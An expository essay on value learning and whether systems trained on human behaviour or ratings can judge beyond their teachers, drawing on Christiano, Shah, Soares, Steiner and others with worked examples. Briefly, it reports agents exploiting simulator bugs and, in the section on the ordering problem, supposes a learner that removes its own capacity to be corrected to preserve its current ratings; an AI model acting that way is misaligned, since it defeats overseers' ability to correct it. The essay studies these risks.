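# Value learning beyond human experience and expert judgement

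## What value learning is, and what it means to go beyond its teachers

Value learning is the attempt to have an AI system use data such as people's actions, ratings or statements to infer what they want, instead of having a programmer write the goal by hand. The people who supply the data are the system's teachers.

Interest in value learning comes largely from the poor record of hand-written goals. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a research agenda written mostly at the AI company DeepMind, point to agents that score well by exploiting a bug in the simulator they train in. They also say that BLEU, the usual automatic score for machine translation, is a poor measure of translation quality, and that a system optimised directly for it produces degenerate output. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2018), in *What is ambitious value learning?*,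 argues that people are unlikely to write down a good goal just by thinking hard, since even small errors can lead to bad results. But machine learning is good at using data to pick one hypothesis out of a vast number, so Shah suggests that it might be able to learn the goal from data.

People disagree about how much to expect of such a system. Its critics want it to judge well in situations no human has ever faced, and to judge better than the best people it could have learned from. A system could meet either demand while failing the other.

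### Policies and reward functions

A *policy* is a rule that fixes what an agent does in each situation. Leike and colleagues take "situation" broadly, as the whole history of what the agent has done and observed so far, and they let the policy give probabilities for the next action instead of a single choice. A *reward function* is a rule that assigns each state or outcome a number, which a system then tries to make large. (Some authors write "utility function"; Shah notes that the choice between the two makes no material difference so long as both can depend on history.)

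The main attraction of learning what people are after, and not just what they do, is that their goals can still apply when circumstances change. For a heating controller, "boiler on below 19 degrees, off above 21" is a policy, while "lose a point for every degree away from 20, and a point for every unit of gas burnt" is a reward function. If the owner moves the controller to a house with thick walls and slow radiators, the policy overshoots, because somebody tuned it to the old house. The reward function still applies, and a system that has it can work out which actions score well in the new house. But a reward function can also be incomplete, as when the owner brings home a newborn baby and wants something the reward function left out.

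### Three ways of learning from people

The simplest method is imitation. The system receives a record of what a teacher did in different situations and fits a policy that reproduces those choices. This method needs no reward function, so nobody needs a theory of why the teacher acted that way. But a system that perfectly imitates a chess club's champion also makes the champion's blunders.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function an agent is pursuing from its behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a policy that scores well. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version, which assumes that the teacher acts optimally for some unknown reward function and searches for one whose best policy reproduces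 what the teacher did. Many reward functions meet this condition, including one that gives every outcome zero, since every action is then as good as any other.

A Bayesian version deals with this by spreading belief over many candidates instead of picking one. For a candidate reward function r, Bayes' rule gives

P(r | actions) = P(actions | r) × P(r) / P(actions)

P(r) is how plausible the candidate was beforehand, and P(actions | r) is the probability that a person with that reward function would act as the teacher did. The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to one.

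Suppose a system watches a driver choose each morning between a motorway and a coast road. It considers two candidate values, speed and scenery, and starts by giving them equal probability. It assumes that a driver who cares about speed takes the motorway nine times in ten, and one who cares about scenery two times in ten. One morning on the motorway raises the probability of "speed" from 0.5 to 0.82, and a second raises it to 0.95. These results depend on the assumed rates, which are an *error model*, an assumption about how a person's behaviour departs from what would best serve that person's values. A worse problem, which statisticians call *misspecification*, arises when the truth is not among the candidates. If the driver takes the motorway because it passes a child's school, each further morning on it still raises the probability of "speed", even though speed is not the reason.

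The third method, preference learning, asks people to choose between things. A teacher sees two answers, or two recordings of an agent at work, and picks the better one; the system then fits a score r that accounts for the choices. The usual link between scores and choices is a formula that statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives 0.73, so the system predicts that people will pick A about 73 times in 100. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Scores of 12 and 11 also give 0.73, because only the gap matters and a score has no meaning on its own. To learn the scores, the system adjusts them to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The formula also models error, since it gives people some chance of picking the lower-scoring option, and a higher chance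 when the two scores are close. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning commonly uses the same exponential form for P(actions | r).

Researchers also combine these methods. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues represent each human value as a separate component of the reward and a person's "value system" as a set of weights on those components, and they adapt both inverse reinforcement learning and preference learning to recover them. They test this in two simulations, one of firefighters and one of drivers choosing routes on a road network inspired by Shanghai's. In the road simulation, the values are correlated, which makes the weights hard to learn. If quick routes also tend to be cheap, it is hard to tell from a driver's choices whether they care more about time or money.

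### Ambitious and narrow value learning

All three methods can serve a modest purpose or a very large one. Shah calls the large one *ambitious value learning*. Its aim is to learn from human behaviour an explicit utility function that captures what humans care about, so that a system more capable than people can maximise it and make the world better for them than they could themselves. He contrasts this with much of the existing work on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function only as a step towards imitation and so, at best, yields a system that matches human performance.

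Shah treats ambitious value learning as a way to *define* the behaviour we would want, and leaves aside the problem of getting a real machine to produce it. He therefore assumes unlimited computing power and unlimited data. He even supposes that one could place a person in any simulated environment, with false memories of the life that led there, and watch what the person does. He acknowledges that these assumptions are enormous. They let him set aside the concern that a utility function learned in one setting becomes invalid in another, a problem any real system would have to deal with.

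*Narrow value learning* means learning what people want in one task or role, while people stay in charge of the larger ends. In *What is narrow value learning?* (2019), Shah contrasts an algorithm that works out which foods he likes with one that works out his life goals and helps him reach them. He admits that his definitions of narrow and ambitious value learning do not line up neatly, because he defined the ambitious kind by the utility function it infers and the narrow kind by the behaviour it produces. Narrow value learning that covered every possible input would be ambitious value learning plus some way of carrying it out. The difference is therefore partly one of degree, and a system for choosing meals can gradually become more ambitious as its owner lets it handle the shopping, then the household budget, then asks it whether to change jobs.

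### What "generalise well" can mean

Every learning system has to generalise to cases that were not in its data. In 2019 the AI safety researcher Charlie Steiner published *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, a response to Armstrong's plan for building a utility function from people's simple preferences. A commenter replied that generalisation is a central problem for all of machine learning, and doubted that learning about values poses a different kind of problem. Steiner answered that "generalise well" covers at least three tasks, and asked the commenter to imagine a large set of human answers to moral questions.

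A system might generalise to new questions from the same source as the ones it was trained on, by predicting what people would answer. Most work on classifying images or sentences is of this type. As the system improves, its answers match the human ones more closely.

Or it might generalise to cases of a new kind, such as moral questions that arise from situations with no counterpart in the data. Steiner gives the example of a system that learns from handwritten numbers from 0 to 20, each labelled with its binary form, and must then give the binary form of 21 or 33. The second is harder. In binary, 21 is 10101, which needs five places, and the numbers from 16 to 20 already use five. But 33 is 100001, which needs a sixth. That place was empty in all the training examples, so a system that merely extends the pattern of its data is likely to leave it empty again, whereas a child who understands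 binary would fill it in. Steiner thinks the designers would probably have to build the system deliberately to learn flexible representations, and give it extra information, for instance from training on some other task.

Steiner's remaining task is to give better answers than the flawed data contains. His example is an agent that watches people play Atari games and ends up playing better than they do. A system succeeds at this task if its answers come closer to what the teachers meant, even where they differ from the answers the teachers would have given. Steiner observed that such systems often contain a model of the human expert, which programmers at the time usually wrote by hand.

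The binary example can be extended to show this too. Suppose that whoever labelled the numbers always wrote 110 for 7, when the right label is 111. A system that matches its labels perfectly repeats the mistake, while one that outputs 111 has done better than its teacher on a number it saw throughout training. To do that, it has to treat the rule behind the other labels as stronger evidence than the label it was given for 7. Anyone can check whether that was right for a number, but a moral answer that doesn't fit the rule might be a slip, or it might be the one case where the teacher saw that the rule does not hold.

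### Two demands, four cases

An *unfamiliar situation* is one unlike those in the data the system learned from, which researchers often call "out of distribution". In a stronger sense, it is one that no human has faced. The difference matters in practice because it determines whether anyone with experience can be asked for help. Children are unfamiliar to a system trained only on data from adult patients, but someone can ask a paediatrician. In the strong sense, there is nobody with experience to ask. *Better than expert* means producing decisions or value judgements superior to those of the best available people, by the standard those people are trying to meet.

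Take an imaginary hospital committee that ranks patients for donated kidneys, and a system that has learned from its past rankings.

| | Matching the expert | Exceeding the expert |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar situation** | Two adults with ordinary medical records need a kidney. The system ranks them as the committee would. | Same two adults. The committee, tired after a long list, overlooks a test result that it would itself call decisive. The system catches it. |
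| **Unfamiliar situation** | A new kind of organ would give one patient two hundred more years of life, and another patient ten. The system gives the ranking the committee would give if asked. | Same new organ. The committee applies its old rule of favouring whoever gains the most years. The system gives a ranking that better serves the purpose of that rule. |

Progress on one demand need not bring progress on the other. A flawless simulation of the committee would satisfy every cell in the left column and neither cell in the right. It would still overlook test results, and it would apply the years-gained rule to the new organ, just as the committee would. A simple program that flags forgotten test results belongs in the top right cell, but it can't help with an organ that adds two centuries of life.

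Steiner's task of predicting new cases of the same kind belongs in the top left cell, and his task of handling cases of a new kind belongs in the bottom left. His task of improving on the data could belong in either cell on the right. His Atari agent belongs in the top right because it plays the same games as its teachers did.

In the bottom left cell, "the ranking the committee would give" may not be a single ranking. In Steiner's example, a person who wants to be healthy and a person who wants to keep their organs in a certain condition may make all the same choices with today's technology. If both were offered a mechanical body, the first might accept it while the second refused. He adds that people who agree on every everyday case can disagree widely about imagined utopias. If the committee members would disagree about the new organ, a system can match some of them or none, and their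 past agreement will not determine which.

### Being better at means and being better about ends

The right-hand column combines two abilities, pursuing a goal better than humans do and understanding better what the goal is. A modern chess engine beats every human player, but nobody thinks it has a deeper understanding of what counts as winning, which the rules of chess fix. Leike and colleagues compare Move 37, played by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, with the agent that exploits a simulator bug. No human would have recommended Move 37, and it turned the game in AlphaGo's favour. Both behaviours are surprising and score well, so telling the brilliant move from the cheat requires knowing what the user wanted.

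In the proposal by Leike and colleagues, a *reward model* learns from the user's feedback what to achieve, and a separate agent learns by trial and error how to achieve it. A teacher can train such an agent to do things the teacher cannot do, because the teacher only judges results and the agent works out which actions lead to them. A system that follows demonstrations will not usually end up far above human level, because the demonstrator has to know roughly how to do the task well. The proposal depends on the assumption that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues acknowledge this and give an exception. Checking the answer to a yes-or-no question can be as hard as finding it, unless the user also asks for an explanation.

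This makes the system better at achieving the goals it is given. The reward model is only as good as the judgements that went into it, and a stronger agent will pursue a mistaken reward as effectively as a correct one. Nothing in the set-up gives the system a better idea than the user has of which goals are worth pursuing.

In the hospital example, a system improves on the committee's means if it predicts more accurately how long each patient will live after surgery. It would have a better grasp of ends if it were better than the committee at weighing years of life against time spent waiting, but what "better" means there is much less clear, because medicine has no rule that settles this trade-off the way the rules of chess define checkmate. In the comments under *What is ambitious value learning?*, Shah suggests that one could in theory rank every possible course of action, take the best,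 and define the target as any utility function for which that course is optimal. A commenter objected that the ranking would itself require hard judgement calls, with no independent standard to show when one was wrong. Shah replied that some best way of making those calls exists in principle, which may be true but doesn't give a designer anything to measure a system against.

An observer also can't always tell whether people value something as a means or as an end. Suppose the committee favours patients who have waited longest. It may do so because it thinks that is fair, in which case survival statistics are irrelevant to the rule. Or it may believe that long waits make people sicker, in which case the statistics could show that the rule is a mistake by the committee's own standards. The past rankings would look the same either way, so a system that learned from them and then dropped the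 rule might be correcting a factual error or overriding a value.

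## The argument that copying human judgement is not enough

A system that predicts a person perfectly will also predict that person's mistakes. In the essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues from this that copying human judgement, however accurately, can't yield decisions better than human ones.

Christiano calls value learning a particularly promising approach, because researchers can already build systems that watch a user, work out what the user wants and help with it, and can deal with difficulties as they appear. But he doubts the underlying assumption that a system can treat a person as a rational agent who makes mistakes, then remove the mistakes and keep the values. He thinks researchers have made very little progress on how to do this in general.

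### From perfect prediction to mimicry

His argument runs as follows:

1. In the long run, many important uses of AI will need decisions better than those of the available experts.
2. A perfectly accurate model of an expert tells a system only what that expert would do.
3. To do better, the system has to depart from the expert's behaviour somewhere, so it needs a way to tell which parts to keep and which to throw out.
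4. Only a model of the expert's mistakes can tell it that.

Everything the system gains over its teacher therefore comes from the error model. Christiano writes that perfect accuracy leads "exactly to human mimicry and no farther", and he calls the error model "the main affair".

Hyperbolic discounting, a bias that Shah discussed on the podcast AXRP (2020), illustrates the problem with copying human judgement. People with this bias discount future rewards more steeply than they could plausibly defend as rational. In the usual formula, a reward of size A that arrives after D days feels worth A / (1 + kD), where k measures impatience. To a woman whose k is 0.25, £50 today feels worth £50 and £60 tomorrow feels worth £48, so she takes the £50. If the choice is instead between £50 in 30 days and £60 in 31, the two feel worth £5.90 and £6.90, so she picks the £60. On day 30, she will switch to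 the £50 if she can.

A system that copies her will pick the £60 and then switch, just as she does. To choose better for her than she does, it has to judge which choice was the mistake. If the mistake is her impatience, the system should wait for the £60. But she may be right to take the £50 and wrong when she plans ahead, because from a month away she can't feel how much she will want the money on the day. Both accounts fit every choice she makes, so a formula that predicts her choices can't be used to identify which one is the mistake.

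Ordinary machine learning doesn't settle which error model is right either, because it scores a model by how accurately it predicts. Two error models that predict the same behaviour get the same score, even if one would lead the system to wait for the £60 and the other would lead it to take the £50.

The error models that Christiano found in existing work were very simple. Some added random noise to the observations of the expert, and others assumed that the expert chooses at random but favours better actions. Christiano thinks people are nothing like rational agents with added noise. Their decisions come from a tangle of processes that evolution shaped for reproduction, and it isn't clear that there is a good answer to what a "perfect" human would do. If someone did find a principled answer to what the brain is optimising, his best single guess is that it would be something like reproductive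 success, which isn't what anyone is looking for. He expects that describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals would be about as hard as modelling human behaviour completely.

One way round the argument is to have people judge results instead of having the system copy their behaviour, as Leike and colleagues propose. But a reward model that perfectly predicts a teacher's ratings also reproduces the mistaken ones, so the system still needs a way to identify them.

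### The easy goal inference problem

Christiano thinks the difficulty would remain even with unlimited data and computing power. He imagines a system that can compute without limit and has the person's complete policy, a lookup table that lists what the person would do after any possible sequence of observations. Its task is to "find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". Christiano calls this the *easy goal inference problem* and thinks it remains wide open. He considers it very tough even for a person in a toy universe who makes fairly simple decisions.

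The task is modest, because the system doesn't have to find the person's exact values or write them down as a utility function. It also has an enormous table to work from. For the woman with the £50, the table records what she would do after winning a lottery, after losing a parent, and after reading every book on ethics in any order.

More data can't help, because the table already contains everything that anyone could observe of her behaviour. Call the account on which her impatience is the mistake M1, and the account on which her planning is the mistake M2. Bayes' rule gives the odds between them:

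P(M1 | table) / P(M2 | table) = [P(table | M1) / P(table | M2)] × [P(M1) / P(M2)]

Both accounts predict the table equally well, so the fraction in the first pair of brackets is 1 and the system ends up with the odds it started with. If the designers thought the two accounts equally likely, the system will still rate them equally likely after seeing everything she would ever do. Only an assumption can favour one account over the other. Shah (2018), in *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, accepts this for the general case, citing an impossibility theorem that nobody can infer both a person's mistakes and their utility function from behaviour without additional assumptions.

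Shah says that most researchers don't expect to solve this problem by leaving the system unsure which function to maximise, though that uncertainty has other uses. Once the system had taken in all possible information, it would maximise the average of the remaining candidate functions. That average is also a single function, so the same problems return.

Adding brain scans to the table would provide new information, but a commenter under *What is ambitious value learning?* pointed out that someone would have to specify how to interpret the scans. Designers can get that specification wrong, just as they can get a hand-written goal wrong.

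Christiano allows that cognitive science might one day provide an answer, but he thinks it much more likely to show that the question wasn't well defined. He is interested in the part of the problem that ordinary progress in AI would leave unsolved. He expects that progress to produce systems that predict people fairly well and match the performance of experts, but neither ability includes a way to separate a person's values from their mistakes.

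### Why stopping at human level may not be an option

A cautious designer might accept all of this and settle for copying human judgement. A system that judged as well as a good doctor or judge would be useful, and its faults would at least be familiar.

Shah writes in *Future directions for ambitious value learning* that if safe methods don't exceed human performance, economic incentives will probably lead people to use unsafe methods that do. On this view, the value of a safe method depends partly on its exceeding human performance, because it can't protect anyone if people abandon it.

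Shah states the premise in a single sentence, without evidence. It depends on unsafe methods delivering better decisions and on customers being able to see that they do. Mimicry also has commercial advantages. A copy of a leading surgeon's judgement that never got tired, and that a thousand hospitals could consult at once, would be worth a great deal even if it never improved on the surgeon. The pressure to abandon safe methods therefore depends on how much more an unsafe system could offer. In medicine or finance the difference could be large, so Shah's premise is plausible there.

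### Situations nobody has faced

The woman choosing between £50 and £60 faces a familiar kind of choice. Critics make a separate argument about cases with no precedent, where it may be unclear what the right answer would be.

People with strong arms tend to have a strong grip, but the person with the strongest arm rarely has the strongest grip. In *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2018) uses this pattern to explain why different measures of happiness rank countries differently. Scandinavian countries come top when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when people report how much positive emotion they feel, and African countries when they report how meaningful their lives are. Everyone still agrees that a healthy millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain. Alexander imagines that children learn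 the word "happy" from cases like this, in which all the ingredients of happiness go together, so the children can't tell from these cases which ingredient the word refers to.

In an invented example, each life has a score s for satisfaction and a score e for positive emotion. Ann has learned to measure happiness as 0.7s + 0.3e, and Ben as 0.3s + 0.7e. The prisoner scores 1 on both and the millionaire scores 9 on both, so Ann and Ben rate each of them identically. But they disagree about a Finn with s = 9 and e = 6 and a Costa Rican with s = 6 and e = 9. Ann rates the Finn 8.1 and the Costa Rican 6.9, and Ben does the reverse. Alexander observes that two such people might agree on 99.9% of questions about happiness and never discover that they meant different things by it.

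Alexander thinks morality works the same way. A utilitarian, a religious believer and a person who lives by strict rules all approve of giving to charity and disapprove of stealing from the poor. But he jokes that, taken far enough, utilitarianism leads to a universe tiled with rats on heroin, and religious morality to people in giant cubes of semiprecious stone, singing songs of praise for ever. He compares the theories to San Francisco Bay Area train lines, which share a track from Balboa Park to West Oakland and then diverge widely. The theories can also conflict within one person. Alexander describes his own moral sense as a wish to follow every line at once, so any route he takes after West Oakland feels wrong to him. He is no longer sure that the comparison with arms and grips fits, because the person with the strongest arm still has a good grip, whereas the best outcome under one moral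 theory can be an abomination under another.

A powerful optimiser tends to choose extreme outcomes, far from the choices most people ever face. In *The Value Learning Problem*, a technical report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Soares (2015) explains this with a theorem from linear programming that the maximum of a linear objective lies at a corner of the space of possibilities. Suppose a system has 100 units of effort to divide between satisfaction and positive emotion, and each unit adds one point to either. If the system maximises Ann's formula, it puts all 100 into satisfaction. Ann rates the result at 70 and Ben rates it at 30, while both would have rated an even split at 50. The system would have made the same choice with weights of 0.51 and 0.49. So a learner can have a person's values almost exactly right, judged by everyday cases, and still produce a result that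 the person would hate.

People may disagree less than this suggests. Alexander says the problem troubles only people who, like him, think that morality has something to do with our own conception of it. Someone who believes in moral facts independent of human opinion should do what is right, though they still need a way to find out what that is. A contribution to the forum discussion *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* adds that human brains are very similar, that people have converged a good deal on morality even though modern life is already far from the conditions they evolved in, and that people with rival values can negotiate and trade. These points concern how far people will disagree in the end, so they are less help to a system that has to act before anyone has thought about a new case.

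#### When the world gains a dimension

Sometimes a new case involves something nobody had reason to consider before, rather than an extreme of something familiar. The AI researcher Kaj Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, takes an example from American law, which traditionally gave landowners control of everything above their land to "an indefinite extent, upwards". Nobody had much reason to ask what that phrase was for until the aeroplane arrived and the rule threatened to make every flight a trespass. Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. Justice Douglas wrote that otherwise every transcontinental flight would expose its operator to countless trespass suits.

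Sotala suggests that the change seemed acceptable because it took little from landowners and opened up new possibilities for travel. Recognising this requires knowing why landowners cared about the space above their land. Economists usually treat preferences as black boxes, recording which option a person picks but not why. A system that had learned landowners' preferences this way would represent them as wanting to own the space above their land without limit, and could not have predicted that they would hardly miss the part where aeroplanes fly.

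In a comment under *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, Sotala asks the general question of how a utility function that covers a world with N dimensions should change if the world turns out to have N + 1. He regards law as a kind of utility function for some of a society's values at a given time, and he would start by studying how people revise laws when the world changes.

Soares describes a related difficulty, in which the system's understanding of the world changes while the world stays the same. In his example, programmers teach a system to make diamond by rewarding it for carbon atoms that are each bonded to four other carbon atoms. The system then adopts a better theory of physics, in which the basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons instead of atoms. If it fails to recognise that a nucleus with six protons is a carbon atom, it can no longer find any diamond in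 its model of the world and becomes indifferent between almost all outcomes.

Soares thinks a safe learner would need to notice when its data gives no guidance and ask, but he doubts that this ability is easy to get right. He imagines a system that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about differences in elevation, and asks whether happy-looking people need to have brains only long after the programmers have lost interest.

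#### When people's own judgement gives out

Christiano's lookup table has an entry for every situation, including those that no human has faced, but the researcher Wei Dai raised a difficulty with such entries in the comments under *What is ambitious value learning?*. He objected that the people a system learns from have the same trouble with unfamiliar situations as machines do. If you give someone different life experiences, Dai argued, you get a different person with different values, so putting one person through many simulated lives will not reveal a single consistent set. Another commenter thought his own values might have been different if he had read the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky before the philosopher Peter Singer rather than after.

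Shah replied that one could start from the person as they are today, with their real memories, and treat everything up to now as part of them. But he conceded that if different experiences make a different person with different values, the search for someone's true utility function is doomed, and so is every other plan in which an AI system maximises expected utility.

Dai has also described a player who discovers that a computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. Dai asks whether the player may switch the game off, and whether it matters if the player saves it first, ever intends to resume it, or knows that identical creatures are living in other copies. Dai argues that gut feelings come from a narrow range of experience and deserve little trust outside it. Leaving the game running isn't automatically safe either, since that might waste resources that could do more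 good elsewhere. A lookup table would record what the player does, even though that might be a guess.

Dai's example is aimed mostly at gut feeling, but people can also reason explicitly. Explicit reasoning has helped people judge situations very different from those in which human judgement evolved, and it seems to have worked well in the ruling on aeroplanes. But that ruling was about property and travel, which judges and legislators understood. The player has much less relevant knowledge to reason from, so Dai's own proposals rely on people first reflecting under better conditions.

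In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, Steiner reaches a similar view from the more ordinary observation that people sometimes say foolish things about far-off situations for immediate reasons, such as protecting their self-image. He would count it as a failure if an AI system did exactly what a human would do in its place, or even what a human would label correct when assembling its training data.

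### Three claims about doing better than people

When critics of copying human judgement say that a system must do better than people, they may mean that it must make better decisions than experts do, that it must understand better than people do what is worth wanting, or that working out what people want takes more skill than any human expert has. Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for the others.

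Christiano starts from the claim about decisions. It is the easiest claim to accept, because a system can satisfy it just by finding better ways to achieve given goals, as with the hospital committee's survival forecasts.

The claim about ends is more controversial. Alexander's and Dai's examples support it, because they suggest that current human values give no answer in some situations. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, add that some human values may be defective even in familiar cases. They draw on "evolutionary debunking arguments", according to which natural selection shaped some of our values in a way that discredits them. People might care more about those who look like them, for example, only because this helped their ancestors to leave descendants. If so, a system that learned human values perfectly would learn some that people have no good reason to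 hold. This assumes that a value can be mistaken, which many philosophers dispute, but Dale and Saad maintain that designers need to deal with these arguments on a wide range of views about what morality is.

The claim about learning concerns what a system must understand before it can serve anyone. Christiano's comparison gives it some support, because if an account of human error is as hard to write as a complete model of human behaviour, no living psychologist could write one. A commenter under *Future directions for ambitious value learning* asked whether an AI system could watch people try to solve philosophical problems and learn to solve them better than people can. Shah thought it might be enough for the system to be uncertain about what people want and to expect them to make systematic mistakes, but he agreed that the problem looked hard and that nobody had yet tackled it.

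The same commenter considered a more modest goal, a system that does not interfere with people's moral thinking. In a world with many AI systems serving different owners, such a system would also have to protect its user from manipulation by the others. It would therefore need to distinguish manipulation from honest argument, which the commenter thought was nearly as hard as doing the philosophy.

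#### The ordering problem

If learning what people want takes more skill than experts have, the system has to become better than any expert at understanding people before it knows what they want. Until then, something else has to guide what it does.

Soares argues that understanding what people meant would not be enough to make a clever system do it. People understand that natural selection made sex pleasurable only because it leads to reproduction, but this knowledge doesn't change what they want or lead them to conclude that contraception is abhorrent. Similarly, a system could understand its designers' intentions perfectly and have no motive to act on them, so the designers have to build in that motive separately.

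Designers may also have to protect the learning process from the system itself. Soares imagines a system that is still learning from labelled examples and, for now, gives its highest ratings to outcomes full of mechanical dolls that imitate happy people. The system predicts that further examples would lower those ratings and lead it to produce fewer dolls. It also finds that it could remove the part of itself that learns from examples, which is its best option by its current ratings. Soares wants designers to build the system so that it rates such actions poorly from the start. In 2015 he knew of preliminary efforts to do this but no complete proposal.

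One possible solution is to separate understanding from acting. Soares notes that a system with a detailed enough model of people might already contain the information designers need, and that the right question might elicit it. In a comment on *What is ambitious value learning?*, Dai suggested building a system that is very good at answering philosophical questions and asking it, "What is my utility function?" A system that only answers questions has less incentive to preserve its early ratings. But its designers would still have to train it to answer better than philosophers do, and to recognise when it had. If they trained it to predict what philosophers would say, it would again be copying human judgement.

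### Driving across town and designing a city

The critique applies to some tasks more than others. Christiano thinks that inferring goals from behaviour can work for driving from A to B, but probably not for designing a city, running a company or setting good policies. In a narrow enough task, people act more or less rationally and a simple error model is roughly right. The approach becomes a problem when decisions have consequences beyond the task.

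Most of what a driver does on the road serves a few aims, such as arriving soon and not hitting anything. When a driver brakes late or drifts out of lane, other drivers, the passengers and the driver would all call it a mistake. A system can therefore assume that people want to arrive safely but occasionally lapse, ignore the lapses, and drive better than the people it learns from without understanding human aims any better than they do. Even in driving, the assumption fails when the journey also serves other parts of the driver's life, as when a driver takes the motorway every morning because it passes a child's school.

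Suppose a system learns from the plans of experienced city planners, who tend to put houses a long way from shops and workplaces. Perhaps they underestimated the traffic, in which case the system should correct that mistake. Or they may have wanted quiet streets and accepted the traffic in exchange. They may also have copied the cities they grew up in without thinking about it. Unlike a driver who brakes late, the planners might disagree about which explanation is right, even years later. A city also lasts long enough for new considerations to arise, as they did for the landowners, so the system would need to know what the quiet streets were for.

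Shah's premise about competition also works differently in the two cases. Anyone can count crashes, so customers can tell when a system drives better than people do, and the market rewards a real improvement. A city's residents may need thirty years to learn whether one plan was better than another, but a developer can see what the flats sell for, just as a company's shareholders can see this quarter's profit. Competition still matters in such fields, but it is likely to favour whichever system does best on the figures buyers can check, whether or not its decisions are better by the standard the experts were trying to meet.

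## The reply that better machine learning will supply the generalisation

One reply to the critique is that it describes an ordinary weakness of learning systems. A system that can't extend what it has learned to new cases will be bad at physics and engineering as well as ethics. On this view, nobody will build a very capable AI without fixing that weakness, and the same fix should work for values. Yudkowsky's critic Hibbard made an early version of this argument, telling him not to assume a system so badly built that "it cannot make discriminations that are trivial to current humans". Yudkowsky disputes this in *Magical Categories*.

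The commenter who argued with Steiner under *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* made this reply at length, borrowing the machine learning researcher Ian Goodfellow's remark that his field has worked on alignment for decades. On this view, recognising objects means learning how people prefer to sort pictures, and the same algorithms and tricks work whether or not the subject is human values. The commenter saw little point in complicated safety schemes that only work around the present limits of generalisation if researchers must improve generalisation anyway.

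Steiner answered that one could equally say these systems learn how people *behave* when they sort pictures, and he doesn't think copying behaviour is enough. He also thinks that training a system purely to predict people pushes it away from the concepts it needs. He places human values in a narrow range of abstraction, above biology and below population statistics. A system with ample computing power can often predict people better by modelling a lower level, such as nerve cells, and it may then generalise in ways no human would.

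The commenter objected that this proves too much. Different brains encode the world differently, yet a traveller who makes an honest effort can learn what people value in a foreign country. Steiner thought the traveller does this by talking to people and learning their concepts. Someone who saw only a snippet of their behaviour would do much worse, and he thought many value learning schemes put the AI in that position.

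John Maxwell, who holds a view similar to the commenter's, later argued this point with the AI safety researcher John Wentworth. Wentworth claimed that a powerful enough predictor, trained on labelled photographs, will model the physical process that produces the label "koala" instead of modelling koalas. Maxwell replied, in *All of John_Maxwell's Comments + Replies*, that the two models get the same score if both classify every koala correctly. He is right if the labels are correct, but when the labellers make mistakes, a model of the labelling process scores better because it predicts the mistakes too. Moral judgements probably contain many more mistakes than koala labels do, and nobody has an error-free set to compare them with.

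### Asking people where the candidates disagree

The commenter didn't think that a system has to generalise perfectly. It only has to know when its model may not apply, and ask. Soares had doubted that this ability would be easy to build, but the commenter proposed a definite procedure, which machine learning researchers call *active learning*:

1. Find every generalisation of the data that seems reasonable.
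2. Construct cases on which those generalisations disagree.
3. Ask people about these cases, and drop the generalisations that give a different answer.
4. Repeat until the remaining ones leave little doubt about what people want in the situation at hand.

Disagreement among the remaining candidates also serves as a warning. The system can act on a new case when they agree about it, but should ask when they don't. Maxwell recommends keeping a diverse range of models that all seem to fit the data. Christiano broadly agreed with training many models and stopping if any of them reports a problem, but added that this works only if nobody has trained the models to raise alarms or to disagree for its own sake.

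The list of candidate goals has to include some that fit the training less well than others. Armstrong, whose research agenda Steiner was discussing, describes a system that might learn from its training either to make people happy or to produce more videos of happy people. The second goal fits the training better, but he thinks the system will be safer if it pursues both.

The hospital committee that ranks patients for kidneys illustrates the procedure. Suppose its past rankings leave three points open, each with two possible answers. Then eight candidate value functions (2 × 2 × 2) reproduce every past ranking. In each question below, the patients are alike except where stated.

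| Open point | Question | Committee's answer | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a long wait count in itself, or only because it makes people sicker? | One patient has waited three years longer, with no harm to their health. Do they go first? | Yes | 4 |
| Do extra years of life count without limit, or only up to fifty per patient? | The hospital can give one patient 200 more years, or two patients 40 more years each. Which should it do? | Help the two patients | 2 |
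| Does youth count in itself, or only because the young gain more years? | A patient of 20 and a patient of 60 would each gain ten years. Does the younger go first? | No | 1 |

The second question works because 200 years beats 80 if all years count, but if years stop counting at fifty, the 200 count as only 50 and lose to 80. Since each good question halves the list, twenty could separate about a million candidates. The first question also settles whether the committee values waiting time as a means or as an end, which no number of past rankings could settle.

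The procedure succeeds only if the right value function is among the eight candidates. If the committee has really been favouring patients with children to look after, all eight are wrong, but the procedure may still select one of them.

It also depends on the answers being correct. Suppose the committee members think that all years count, but answer the second question wrongly because they can't really imagine a life of 250 years. The system then rejects the true candidate and keeps a single wrong one. Since no other candidate remains to conflict with it, nothing prompts the system to ask again.

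A more careful system would lower a candidate's probability instead of dropping it. If it starts with the eight candidates equally likely and assumes the committee's three answers are right 95%, 60% and 95% of the time, the leading candidate gets a probability of 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.54. The candidate that differs only on the second point gets 0.36. This system at least has a reason to keep asking, and asking more people will help if they make their mistakes independently. When each person is right 60% of the time, the majority among 101 people is right about 98% of the time.

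But people may share a mistake. Suppose 61 of the 101 give the wrong answer because none of them can imagine such a long life. A system that treats all 101 answers as independent and each 60% reliable will favour the wrong candidate by about 5,000 to 1.

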